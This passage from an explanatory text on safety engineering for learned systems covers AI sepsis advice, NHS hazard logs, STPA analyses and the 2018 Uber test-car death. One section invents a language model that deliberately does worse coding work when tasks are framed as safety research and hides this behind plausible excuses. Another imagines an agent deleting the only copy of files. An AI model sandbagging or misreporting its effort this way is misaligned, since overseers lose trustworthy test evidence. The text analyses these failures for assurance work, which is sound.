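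If doctors let 17 per cent of unsafe advice through, they reduce the danger about sixfold. The retrained AI Clinician broke a rule in 1.9 per cent of decisions, so about one decision in 300 would both break a rule and get past the doctor. With a decision every four hours for each patient, a unit with ten sepsis patients would have one such decision about every five days. This is a rough illustration, because the invented advice was not a sample of the program's actual errors.

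Unsafe advice would probably be harder to catch on real wards. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and received unsafe advice a third of the time. A doctor who sees it once in fifty decisions could much more easily stop looking for it. The unsafe doses were also extreme, chosen so that most doctors would consider them inappropriate. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a pilot in which doctors agreed with 93 per cent of the safe and unsafe labels.

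The barrier is also doubtful because the program learned from records in which doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. A doctor inclined to do the same has no reason to stop a program that recommends leaving it untreated. The doctor and the program can therefore fail together, like the rover's camera and ultrasonic sensor.

Explanations may not help much either. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 doctors and found that they looked at the AI screen 37 per cent more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They did not look more at the AI's explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

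A larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging about doctors' judgement. The researchers first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its advice improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but was significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical-care doctors six complex decisions with advice from the system. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed it. Those who saw a less prescriptive form of advice chose it only 42.9 per cent of the time. Doctors plainly do more than follow the advice, but they still often missed the optimal treatment, which the study had to define in a field that disputes it.

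None of these experiments shows whether patients do better. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a November 2026 review, notes that deaths were lower when doctors' doses happened to match the AI Clinician's, but this doesn't show that following it helps, and the review calls for randomised comparisons. Until those are done, it is reasonable to count the doctor as a partial barrier and to put a filter in front of the doctor for any hazard that can be written as a rule.

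### Two hazard logs

The AI Clinician is a proof of concept, and its developers say it is not meant for use as it stands. If a company turned it into a product for the National Health Service in England, the manufacturer would have to follow the safety standard DCB0129, and each organisation using the product would have to follow DCB0160. Both standards require a clinical risk assessment and a safety case, supported by a *hazard log* that records each hazard, its causes and the measures against it. The manufacturer and each user organisation have a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, who carries out the assessment.

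Here is how rule A might appear in the two logs. The entries are invented.

| | Manufacturer (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The software advises no treatment for very low blood pressure | A doctor on this ward follows that advice |
| Possible cause | The program groups the patient with healthier ones | The ward's monitor sends an old reading; no senior doctor is on shift |
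| Control | A filter blocks the advice | A check on the data link; a senior doctor on call |
| Evidence | Tests of the filter, breaches counted in past records | A trial on the ward, staffing and training records |

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can reuse its safety case, but every hospital needs its own. This makes sense because the manufacturer knows its software and the hospital knows its staffing. The weak point is a control such as "the doctor reviews the advice", which the manufacturer can write in its hazard log but only the hospital can make work.

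Many of these records do not exist. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. In the median organisation, only 25.6 per cent of digital tools had both safety cases. Across all the tools with data, 70.1 per cent had no documented assurance. Tools without this paperwork are not necessarily dangerous. However, nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a hospital can go without a hazard log for years before anyone notices.

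The current versions date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not deal adequately with AI. It describes them as mandatory, though the legal duty is only to "have regard to" them. Legal changes in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance from IT suppliers as well as health bodies. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, a consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England will next publish a summary of the responses and a proposed approach.

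Responsibility for a bad outcome is less settled than responsibility for the logs. A national commission set up by the medicines and devices regulator published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government has accepted them all, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants contracts to state which risk controls the manufacturer provides and which the hospital provides, so that frontline staff do not bear all the responsibility. Medical Protection, which represents doctors, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI errors, but regretted that the commission made no specific proposal to update product liability law.

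The commission also held that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. A doctor can be expected to question a maximum dose of vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The doctor would find it much harder to notice that the program had assigned a patient to the wrong group, out of 750, and recommended a dose that looked ordinary.

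## Language models and trained controllers: analysing the control loop

The sepsis researchers wrote rules for the program's doses and ran separate experiments on the doctors who read them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers the program and the doctors in one analysis. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed it because many accidents involve parts that work as specified but interact badly, as MCAS and the pilots did. Analysts draw a diagram showing each controller (a person or machine that gives commands), what it controls and the feedback it receives, and then ask when each command would be dangerous. They can begin without knowing how a controller makes decisions, which makes the method attractive for learned components.

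### From losses to constraints

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts with losses, which can be anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a failed mission or leaked data. Analysts then list the hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, as states of the whole system. One example, labelled H-4, is "Aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground". "Brake failure" doesn't qualify because it is a cause, and naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. The Handbook divides H-4 into parts, such as too little deceleration on landing (H-4.1) and deceleration after V1 during take-off (H-4.3). Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so H-4.3 becomes the requirement that the aircraft must not decelerate after V1 during take-off.

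The next step is to draw the *control structure*. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, sends *control actions* to a process and receives *feedback* from it. Each controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the state of the process, which can be wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced false touchdown signals, which the software requirements did not cover, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface.

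Missing feedback can do as much damage as false feedback. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Changing the simulator's software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

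Analysts then take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for an aircraft's automatic brake, with illustrative entries:

| The brake command is | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The crew armed the automatic brake, but it does not act after landing | H-4.1 |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It brakes during a normal take-off | H-4.3 |
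| Given too early, too late or out of order | It starts to brake several seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It releases while the aircraft is still moving fast | H-4.1 |

A complete entry has five parts. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a Japanese guide, separates the Handbook's take-off example into the source (the automatic brake), the type (provides), the control action (the brake command), the context (during a normal take-off) and the hazard (H-4.3). The four forms are closely related to Pumfrey's guide words for software. STPA adds the context and also applies the same questions to commands given by people.

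The last step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give the unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect. An automatic brake also has to stop the aircraft when the pilots abandon a take-off, so it must infer from signals such as the throttle position whether they have done so. If it wrongly infers that they have, it will brake during a normal take-off even if its code has no errors. Each scenario leads to a further constraint, such as that the brake must detect two independent signs of an abandoned take-off before it acts.

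Two teams can still fill in such tables differently. John Thomas, the Handbook's co-author, found that people had applied STPA without rigorous procedures, and wrote a report that gives it a formal mathematical structure. The structure makes it easier to check that no one has skipped a combination of command and context, but the analyst still has to choose which commands and contexts to combine.

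### The wheel brakes, analysed again

Leveson and her colleagues tested the method on the brake engineers' example. *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* is the conference version of a longer MIT report from 2014. The report concluded that STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, "particularly those associated with software, human factors and operations" (quoted in Fabre, 2014, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers).

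SAE's example already has a numbered requirement against braking after V1, so the hazard was not new. The standard process gives the condition a probability limit and its software an assurance level, while an STPA analyst asks how software that meets its requirements could still command the braking.

In SAE's fault tree for loss of braking, the crew matter mainly because a warning might not reach them. STPA treats them as controllers, so the analyst also has to ask why they might not press the pedals. For example, they might wrongly believe they have armed the automatic brake. No component has failed in that scenario, so a tree of component failures leaves it out.

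The MIT report describes the goal of STPA as finding detailed scenarios to eliminate or control, rather than showing that a design meets its reliability goals. It also says that developers still need the verification work in DO-178C. STPA gives no probabilities, so an engineer who wanted to know whether a shared valve or three hydraulic supplies contributed more to the loss of braking would still have to draw the fault tree.

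Other engineers on the mailing list offered a defence. Matthew Squair objected that the comparison was with a worked example in a guidance document. This is a fair objection, because a textbook example leaves out much of what a real team would do. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied that redoing a worked example is a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. In 2010 Daniel Jackson had reworked an STPA example from one of Leveson's books using a modelling language called Alloy, and found things that the STPA analysis had missed. A member of Ladkin's group then found more that Jackson seemed to have missed.

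Ladkin nevertheless agreed that the traditional methods miss hazards, and cited two real cases. They missed a software error that made a Boeing 777 pitch without a command after leaving Perth in 2005. They also missed the possibility that an Airbus A330's flight computers would accept false spikes of data, which happened in 2008 and injured people on board. But he disagreed about the remedy, because he thought engineers could do much better by adding completeness checks to FMEA and fault trees, without learning a new model of accidents.

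Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, claim that in every evaluation it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. But in a comparison on a car's forward collision avoidance system, FMEA and STPA gave similar results.

Aviation regulators have since run a better test. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on an FAA-sponsored project involving about 20 FAA specialists and others from EASA, NASA, the Brazilian regulator and the UN's aviation agency. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard process. The organisers then revealed safety problems that had come up in operation, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants had found real flaws that the original teams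 had missed.

Withholding the answers makes this stronger evidence than a reworked textbook example. But the first author also co-wrote the Handbook, the original teams did not get to try again with their own methods, and the conclusions rest largely on surveys of the participants. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they already knew how those flights had ended. An STPA analyst would have drawn the pilots as controllers and asked what information reached them, but somebody would still have had to measure how long the pilots took to respond.

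Thomas and Van Houdt also write that a manufacturer that finds a new weakness with a new method has little reason to show the result to a regulator that never asked for it, because the disclosure could delay certification. They add that a successful STPA project needs an expert facilitator, typically with years of experience on large projects. The method's results therefore depend heavily on who applies it, as the results of fault tree analysis do.

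### Three applications to learned systems

Published uses of STPA on learned systems vary widely in what they analyse. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) stud​ies how people develop and operate three AI systems. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to a drone controller trained by reinforcement learning. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays.

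| Study | What the analysts reported | Kind of problem | Comparison with another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | 14 losses and nine control diagrams; no total for hazards | Malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, poor coordination | None |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Three hazards; four unsafe control actions for one of three subtasks | Avoiding an obstacle too late, too weakly, needlessly or not at all | None |
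| Stefanakos and colleagues | 35 unsafe control actions and seven common user errors | Mistakes by radiographers and patients | SHARD, but on a different part of the problem |

Rismani and colleagues studied a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The losses they consider range from a baby's death to a loss of creativity. The most instructive examples come from development. The sepsis warning is supposed to alert clinicians before they suspect an infection, but the people preparing the training data might include a variable that already reflects the clinicians' suspicion. The model could then look accurate on past records but be of little use on the ward. An analyst who examined only the finished model might not trace this problem to the data preparation.

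In the same study, Rismani and colleagues found that developers control a network's training data and design but not what it learns, which limits how well an analyst using STPA can draw a boundary around the model itself. They also note that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a pump better than two people making a decision together.

Senczyszyn and colleagues had to analyse the model itself, because their controller is a single network that turns sensor readings into movements. It flies a small simulated drone through a forest to deliver a package. The network has no internal modules to draw, so they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and analysed the controller's behaviour in each. They then replaced much of the reasoning about loss scenarios with experiments.

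For obstacle avoidance, they started the drone on one side of a tree and its target on the other, and raised the wind:

| Wind speed | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90 per cent. The study traced most failures to avoidance commands of the wrong strength, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s and around obstacles like those in training.

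That conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's own analysis. The first hazard it lists is that the drone comes within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, and this happened even in the baseline test with one tree and no wind. The paper counts those flights as successes because the drone reached the other side. STPA defines a hazard as a state to avoid, whether or not it leads to a crash, so the drone had already violated the constraint in the easiest conditions.

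The sample is also small. The baseline test consisted of 20 flights, and 20 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. If the figure for 4.5 m/s also comes from 20 flights, its single failure is compatible with a rate of about one in five. The team changed the reward to penalise close passes and added training in wind, but has not yet published the results. The study also does not show that STPA was necessary, since testing the drone in wind would have revealed the same drop without it. STPA's contribution was that the team defined beforehand what counted as unsafe, although it then partly ignored that definition.

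The mammography robot has two arms that support people who cannot hold the required posture, because staff cannot stay to support them during the radiation exposure. Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD for technical and procedural faults and STPA only for the people involved. They rated 19 of the 35 unsafe actions as high hazards. For instance, a radiographer might approve a movement before the patient's posture has settled, or a patient might be unable to tell anyone that the robot is causing pain. Training can do little for patients, who would typically use the robot once every three years.

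The team used the results to tighten all 19 of its original requirements and add eight. Under one new requirement, the X-ray stays locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. The team attributed 13 of the 27 final requirements to SHARD alone, seven to STPA alone and seven to both. These figures show that an analysis of the robot's faults alone would have missed several useful requirements, but they can't show which method finds more, because the team gave each a different job. The hazard ratings are qualitative, and nobody has yet tried the revised design in a clinic.

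### An agent that can change files

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes of harm in advanced AI systems that unstructured hazard analysis may miss. To see how such an analysis proceeds, suppose a company lets a language-model agent change files on a shared drive, and an employee asks it to free some disk space.

The agent is the controller and the files are the process. The agent's control actions are to create, edit, move and delete files. Its feedback is directory listings, file contents and error messages. The employee is a controller above the agent, who gives it the task and sees a summary at the end. The loss is that somebody's work disappears, and the hazard is that the drive no longer holds a usable copy of a file that somebody needs.

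| The delete command is | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves old temporary files in place, and the full drive prevents a colleague from saving new work |
| Given when it causes a hazard | It deletes a folder containing the only copy of some results |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | It deletes the originals before checking that the compressed copy opens |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It goes on deleting after it has freed enough space |

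Take the folder with the only copy. The full entry would be that the agent deletes a folder while it contains the only copy of files that somebody needs. There are several ways this could happen:

- A directory listing gives names, sizes and dates, but not whether a copy exists elsewhere.
- The folder is called "old_results", and the agent takes "old" to mean "no longer needed".
- A colleague saves a new file in the folder after the agent has looked at it.
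- The agent takes "free some disk space" as permission to delete anything large.
- The agent chooses the right folder, but a shortcut inside it leads the delete command to another one.

Better feedback would help with the missing information about copies, and a clearer instruction would help with the misunderstood permission. But each of these remedies deals with one cause, and the list is certainly incomplete. The constraint can be more general: *no action by the agent may remove the last recoverable copy of a file.*

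A conventional program can enforce this constraint, in the same way as a run-time monitor on an aircraft. The program sits between the agent and the drive. Before carrying out any command that would delete or change a file, it saves the existing version in a store that the agent has no permission to alter, and keeps it there for 30 days. The rule has to cover edits as well as deletions, because saving an empty document over a full one also destroys its contents. A tester can check the constraint by issuing each type of command and then restoring the file, and the result doesn't depend on why the agent issued the command. The record then links the loss, the hazard and the constraint to a program and a test, with no gap at the language model.

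Under this constraint, deleted files take up storage for another month. The constraint also does not protect against errors that nobody notices in time. Suppose the agent edits 200 files a day, one edit in 1,000 introduces a wrong figure, and people notice half of the wrong figures within 30 days. About once every ten days, a backup will then expire before anyone notices the error. No simple program can prevent this, because it would need the correct figure to check against. The analyst can ask for more feedback, such as a daily list of changed numbers for the file's owner to review, but this barrier depends on the owner's attention.

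### When the description of a task changes the work

The context of a command to the automatic brake consists of physical facts that a tester can set, such as speed and throttle position. A language model's context also includes the wording of the request and what the model infers from it about the purpose of the work, so two differently worded requests for the same change to the same file can produce different actions.

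The quality of the work could differ too. In an invented example, a model completes 16 per cent of a set of hard coding tasks when the request presents them as research into AI capabilities, but only 10 per cent when it presents them as safety research. The model gives no sign that it is doing worse work in the second case.

An open refusal would be better feedback than a poor result with a plausible excuse, because the developer would know that the model had not done the work. A developer who receives the excuse may conclude that the problem is hard.

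Such a difference would damage test evidence in a way that the earlier cases did not. If a company used this model to look for faults in another AI system that contained 100 of them, and the same success rates applied, the model would find 16 with full effort and 10 with reduced effort. The shorter list would make the system under test look safer, and a reader would have no way to tell whether the model had reduced its effort.

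Running more tests does not correct the error. By the 3/λ rule, 3,000 tasks without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, but only for tasks that the model processes in the same way as those 3,000. Ariane's engineers had a similar gap between test and service conditions, but they could have closed it by testing with the right trajectory. A tester cannot be sure which features of a request will strongly affect a language model's output.

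Testers can look for the problem by giving the model the same task under different descriptions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 16 to 10 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level, they need about 490 independent items under each description. To detect a drop from 16 to 15 per cent, they need more than 20,000. They would also have to repeat the test for new versions of the model, because further training can change how it responds to a description.

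STPA helps partly here. An analyst who draws the task description as an input to the controller will ask what happens if the model misreads it, and can require paired tests or independent checks of the work. But the list of possible descriptions is as open-ended as the list of lighting conditions for a camera, and STPA gives the analyst no way to know when the list is complete. The analyst can also write a constraint that the model must not present deliberately poor work as its best, but can't enforce it with a simple program like the one that protects the files.

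### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

A developer may argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe because the model is not capable enough. An assessor could accept that argument and still doubt that the developer's safeguards would hold if the model were more capable.

Limited capability is a reasonable basis for a safety argument. The port tractor's speed limiter works on the same principle, since it caps the energy of a collision whatever the network does. But the tractor's limit will be the same next year, while developers are trying to make each new language model more capable. A safety case that relies on limited capability therefore gets weaker with every release, unless evidence about safeguards or the model's aims replaces that argument.

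The argument also depends on measuring a model's abilities accurately. If a model's performance changes with how a request describes the task, its score could understate its ability. An assessor who treats a low score as evidence of safety therefore needs some evidence that the model did not underperform on the test.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby compared safety frameworks for advanced AI with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls. They worried that developers draw system boundaries too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. They also warned that the assurance methods lack the theories needed to assure a model's behaviour, and that critical systems require confidence orders of magnitude beyond what everyday methods can provide.

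STPA addresses the complaint about boundaries well, because it includes users, developers and managers in the diagram. It does little for the other complaints, since it sets no tolerable rate of harm and supplies no theory of how a language model will behave on an untried task. For brake software, the semantics of the programming language provide such a theory, so an engineer can work out from the code what the program will do with a new input. An engineer assessing a language model has to rely on test results, which may not carry over to new tasks.

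The program that saves old file versions doesn't need that theory, because it works however the agent interprets its instructions. A company that uses models to test other models has no equivalent safeguard, since the harm comes from faults the testing model doesn't report. The company can have people repeat a random sample of the work, which is slow and expensive but measures quality without relying on the model's own reports.

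## The 2018 Uber test-car death: who answers for a learned component

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down. The car recorded its software's output at each moment, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents that record. From it, we can identify which links in the chain from hazard to tested code broke, and compare those failures with who was held responsible for the death.

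### Six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, radars and laser scanner. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit road. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk, from a median with a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
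| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a typical goal for its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again, and without them it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, but Herzberg was walking across the lanes.

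Uber had not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To limit false alarms, Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. When the second ended, it would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently. It did this 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

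A rough calculation suggests that suppressing braking for one second made little difference by itself. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when that second began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would have reached the point of impact at about 35 mph. Under the limit that Uber adopted after the crash, which was four times as high, it would have slowed to about 23 mph by then.

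Earlier braking would have helped much more, because a slower car gives a pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo's emergency brake was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its brake switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors. But when Thatcham Research in Britain repeated the crash on a test track with a dummy, the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed greatly.

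### Five links

The NTSB notes that the system relied on machine learning but does not specify which parts were learned. The classifier is the most likely one, while the rule that discarded past positions appears to have been an ordinary design decision.

| Link | What went wrong | What people already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian | A system under development would make errors |
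| Conventional prediction code | It discarded her past positions at each new label and had no goal for mid-block crossings | Uber's drivers regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks |
| Reliance on the driver | Uber left emergencies to one person, without a prompt warning | Uber had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule in the previous year |
| Safety management | Uber had no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager | Its cars already had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the video |
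| Outside check | Arizona did not review test plans, and federal safety reports were voluntary | California already required a testing permit |

The earlier cases make this kind of classifier error unsurprising. But an engineer could easily have required the prediction code to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and could have tested that requirement without a neural network. The software would then have had several seconds of evidence that something, whatever it was, was moving towards the car's lane.

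Traceability should have led to such a requirement. Uber trained its drivers with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, so somebody in the company had identified the hazard, but Uber did not make it a requirement for the prediction code. After the crash, Uber changed the code to keep past positions and to allow for mid-block crossings. In Uber's simulation of the same scene, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because the developers knew which case the software had to pass, the simulation shows that they corrected this error but gives little evidence about the next one.

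Uber's driving record could not have exposed the problem reliably. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. By the 3/λ rule, that distance without a death supports only the claim that the death rate is at most one per 187,000 miles, while the American average is roughly one per 80 million miles.

The NTSB found that the driver had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. Fox News reported that, according to her lawyers, the show was only playing and she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

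The operator had completed the route 73 times without a crash, and the NTSB sees her distraction as typical of people who supervise reliable automation. Uber had made such distraction more likely about five months before the crash, when it removed the second employee from each car. The NTSB accepts that a new tablet had made the second employee's note-taking easier. But that person could also watch the road, and made it harder for an operator to watch television unnoticed.

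A regulator was responsible for checking Boeing's 737 MAX, though it could delegate those checks, whereas nobody outside Uber had to examine the company's plans in Arizona. Federal guidance listed 12 safety topics, but reporting on them was voluntary and the regulator did not evaluate the reports. By the time of the NTSB's investigation, 16 developers had submitted a report, while 62 held testing permits in California.

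### Who was held to account

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case, the Yavapai County Attorney, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable.

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). KTNV reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour under the plea agreement if she completed probation.

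The NTSB also put the driver first, giving the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. However, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

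Still, the order of the list is open to question. If people predictably stop watching, a driver's inattention is partly a result of a design that depended on the driver's attention. The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". The only person convicted of a crime was the employee with the least influence over the software, the disabled brakes and the staffing. She was still at fault, because she knew the phone rule and could have prevented the death by watching the road.

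### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Nobody can fully predict their behaviour, so it seems unfair to hold anybody responsible for it. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recounts how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later split the gap into four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to those affected, nobody who answers to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next accident.

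Simon Burton and colleagues gave the argument an engineering basis in *Mind the Gaps* (2020). They start from the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. This difference grows when the system operates in open-ended surroundings, is hard to predict, or takes over decisions that people used to make. People are usually considered morally responsible only if they knew what might happen and had control over it. Burton and colleagues argue that if nobody could write down the right behaviour for a situation, it is doubtful that anybody had enough knowledge or control. They also describe a legal gap, in which a victim may struggle to get compensation because no person or company was clearly at fault.

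*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) applies similar reasoning to generative AI, whose users often cannot tell how an output was produced and have limited means of influencing it.

Critics argue that people are still responsible. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" and holds designers responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking its output. A company may be unable to predict a particular error, but it decides whether to put the system on a public road, at what speed and with what protection. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of positions, from the view that the gap cannot be closed to the view that existing institutions can deal with it.

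The disagreement depends on how much a person must know to be responsible. Critics think general knowledge is enough, such as knowing that a classifier will sometimes mislabel people. If a person must also foresee roughly how the harm will happen, nobody will meet the condition in more of these accidents.

The Tempe crash supports the critics on either standard. Uber knew that its system made errors, that people crossed the road outside crosswalks, and that some of its drivers used their phones. It controlled the prediction code, the brakes and the number of people in the car. The specification was incomplete, but the company had already included the missing case in its training course.

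Responsibility would be harder to assign if a company had kept the tracking history, the Volvo brakes and two alert drivers, and its car had still hit someone because of a combination of clothing and light that no reasonable test would have included. Blaming a particular engineer would be unfair, but the company could still owe compensation, because the law can require payment without proof of fault. Uber's decision to remove the second driver to put more cars on the road was hardly a tragic choice, so it does not fit John Danaher's argument that responsibility gaps can sometimes be welcome because they spare people the burden of such choices.

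Much of the dispute comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Zoe Porter and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), distinguish four kinds, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *What's my role?* (2024) summarises them for safety engineers. The last column applies them to the Tempe crash.

| Kind | Meaning | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The duties of a job or position | The driver had to watch the road, and the head of operations doubled as safety manager |
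| Causal | Having helped to bring the event about | The classifier, the prediction code, the driver, Uber's managers and Herzberg's own crossing |
| Legal liability | Having to pay, obey an order or face punishment | The driver's sentence and Uber's settlement |
| Moral | Deserving blame or praise | The driver for her inattention and, more contentiously, the managers who relied on it |

One kind of responsibility can exist without the others. A classifier can be a cause of a death, but it cannot pay damages or deserve blame. An employer can be liable for an employee's act without having caused it. The statement "Uber was responsible" may therefore be true in one sense and false in another, and a prosecutor's decision settles only part of one row of the table.

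For engineers, role responsibility is the most useful kind because they can assign it before an accident. *What's my role?* mentions three ways this assignment can fail: nobody has the task, two people have it, or the person who has it hasn't been told. Uber's failure with mid-block crossings appears to be the first kind. Drivers had a duty to look out for pedestrians crossing mid-block, but the NTSB describes no one whose job was to make sure the software could predict how those pedestrians would move.

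### New rules for driverless cars

In 2020, UL, an American safety organisation, published UL 4600, the standard that railway researchers proposed using for their driverless freight train. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, including road users who behave unexpectedly. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would reveal false claims in the safety case. It does not set an acceptable crash rate, and following it is voluntary. Its lists would probably have made it harder to overlook people crossing mid-block, although a developer can still address a listed topic badly.

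The United Nations adopted global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, run credible tests, and give structured evidence that the vehicle's system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report its performance in service and fit a data recorder. These duties closely match what Uber lacked in 2018. But "no unreasonable risk" doesn't set a numerical limit, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is reasonable.

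The rules' legal force will vary by country. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US have endorsed them, and describes them as a Global Technical Regulation. That type of UN rule binds manufacturers only after a country writes it into its own law, so the US endorsement does not yet bind American developers.

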